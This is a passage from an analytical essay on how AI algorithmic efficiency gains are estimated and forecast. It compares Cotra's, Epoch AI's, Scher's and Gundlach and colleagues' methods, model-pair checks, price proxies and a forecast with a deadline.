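The split is rough because the third row also uses a different method from the second, but about half of the error comes from a new estimate for image recognition, and another fifth from switching to language models. Only the first step was Cotra's own judgement. She had lowered the rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained yet. She also wrote that this was the part of her model she had thought about least.

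Even the direction of the error is uncertain. If the true rate was 10-fold a year, Epoch AI's current best guess, Cotra's forecast was too low by almost three doublings a year instead of 1.2. If Whitfill's ninefold correction is right, the true rate was 1.13-fold a year and Cotra's forecast was too high.

Economists have a similar problem with gross domestic product, which statistical offices revise for years after first publishing it. They keep dated copies of the data, called vintages, so that they can see what a forecaster knew at the time. With saved vintages, an efficiency forecast could be scored in four steps:

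1. Apply the original method to the original data to reproduce the rate behind the forecast.
2. Apply the same method to today's data for the same years. Any difference is a revised estimate of the past.
3. Apply the new method to today's data, still for the same years. Any further difference comes from the changed definition.
4. Apply the new method to the years after the forecast. Only this last difference can show a change of pace, and it still contains estimation error.

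The 2024 regression shows why the second step matters. According to Epoch AI, recalculating with updated data widened the regression's published 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, although the central estimate stayed at 3-fold. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, which made little difference.

The third step is often impossible. The rise from 3-fold a year for 2012–2023 to Scher's 16-fold a year for 2023–2025 may not be an acceleration, because Scher also switched from loss to benchmarks and included gains from post-training and distillation. He can't apply his method to the earlier years because his data contain almost no models from before GPT-4. Ho and colleagues covered similar years with a similar method, and their estimate is closer to Scher's. They found that the compute needed for fixed ranges of capability fell by a median of about 10-fold a year, but their results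 ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, a much wider spread than the gap between the two estimates.

### Gains that grow with compute

All these methods summarize progress as one rate, which may be a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain the 2024 paper estimated for 2012–2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The tested improvements and others from the literature together accounted for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

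The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gave 21.7-fold, but the combined improvements saved only 7.9-fold.

Switching from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers saved more compute when the target was harder. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a log scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

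If larger training runs benefit more from an existing invention, measured efficiency can keep improving without new ones. A slowdown in compute growth would then slow efficiency gains too, so errors in forecasts of compute and efficiency would be correlated. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. It can look exponential compared with an LSTM and be close to zero compared with a later network, so a forecast has no definite outcome unless it names its baseline.

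The evidence for this is limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, but the conclusions are extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP. The experiments also left out post-training and better data. Epoch AI thinks data quality better explains why capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Earlier studies of other architectures and optimizers mostly found that gains changed little with scale.

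The paper's estimate of the total gain has changed between versions. Epoch AI's review quotes a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, while a later version of the paper gives 3,360-fold, although the two figures may refer to slightly different amounts of compute.

### Comparing pairs of models

A more direct check is to compare the training compute of an older model and a later one that matches its score. The two models should be years apart, because errors in the compute estimates matter more over short gaps. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, their ratio is typically off by a factor of about 2.7. Over five years, that error changes the estimated yearly rate by a factor of only 1.2, but over one month it changes the rate by a factor of about 130,000. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues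 note that a careless calculation would turn this into an efficiency gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year.

Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came out about five years later and used the same amount of training compute. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Results from other GPT models give a rough estimate of how much compute that score would once have required, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The long gap makes this a fairly robust check, but it covers only one pair of models and one test.

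Scher's own check compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about one-eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, and Scher estimates that running the whole index with it costs about $38, roughly 11 times the $3.40 for the older model. Scher thinks running costs are too low to matter much for catastrophic risks, but Shah argues that they matter for the most demanding tasks currently worth automating.

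### Prices as a proxy

Prices are public, so they are easier to check than training compute. Scher found that the price per token (a short piece of text) for a given index score fell 37-fold a year at the median level. However, newer models often write more tokens per answer. Scher cites *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the full cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The fall was about 3-fold a year when they included only open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices.

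This matches the 2024 regression, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both alongside a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the agreement is weak evidence, because one figure measures the cost of running models and another measures the compute needed to train them. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did with the Qwen models.

### A forecast with a deadline

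Scher also made a forecast specific enough to check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Scher predicted that within a year, a model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, one-twentieth as much. His 80% interval ran from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. If efficiency improved only 3-fold, the model would need about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval but outside Shah's.

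The deadline has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, as Scher had expected, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Scher published his code and his data as of December 2025, which fixes the starting point. To score the two forecasts, someone would still have to run efficient 2026 models on the 2025 version of the index and estimate their training compute.
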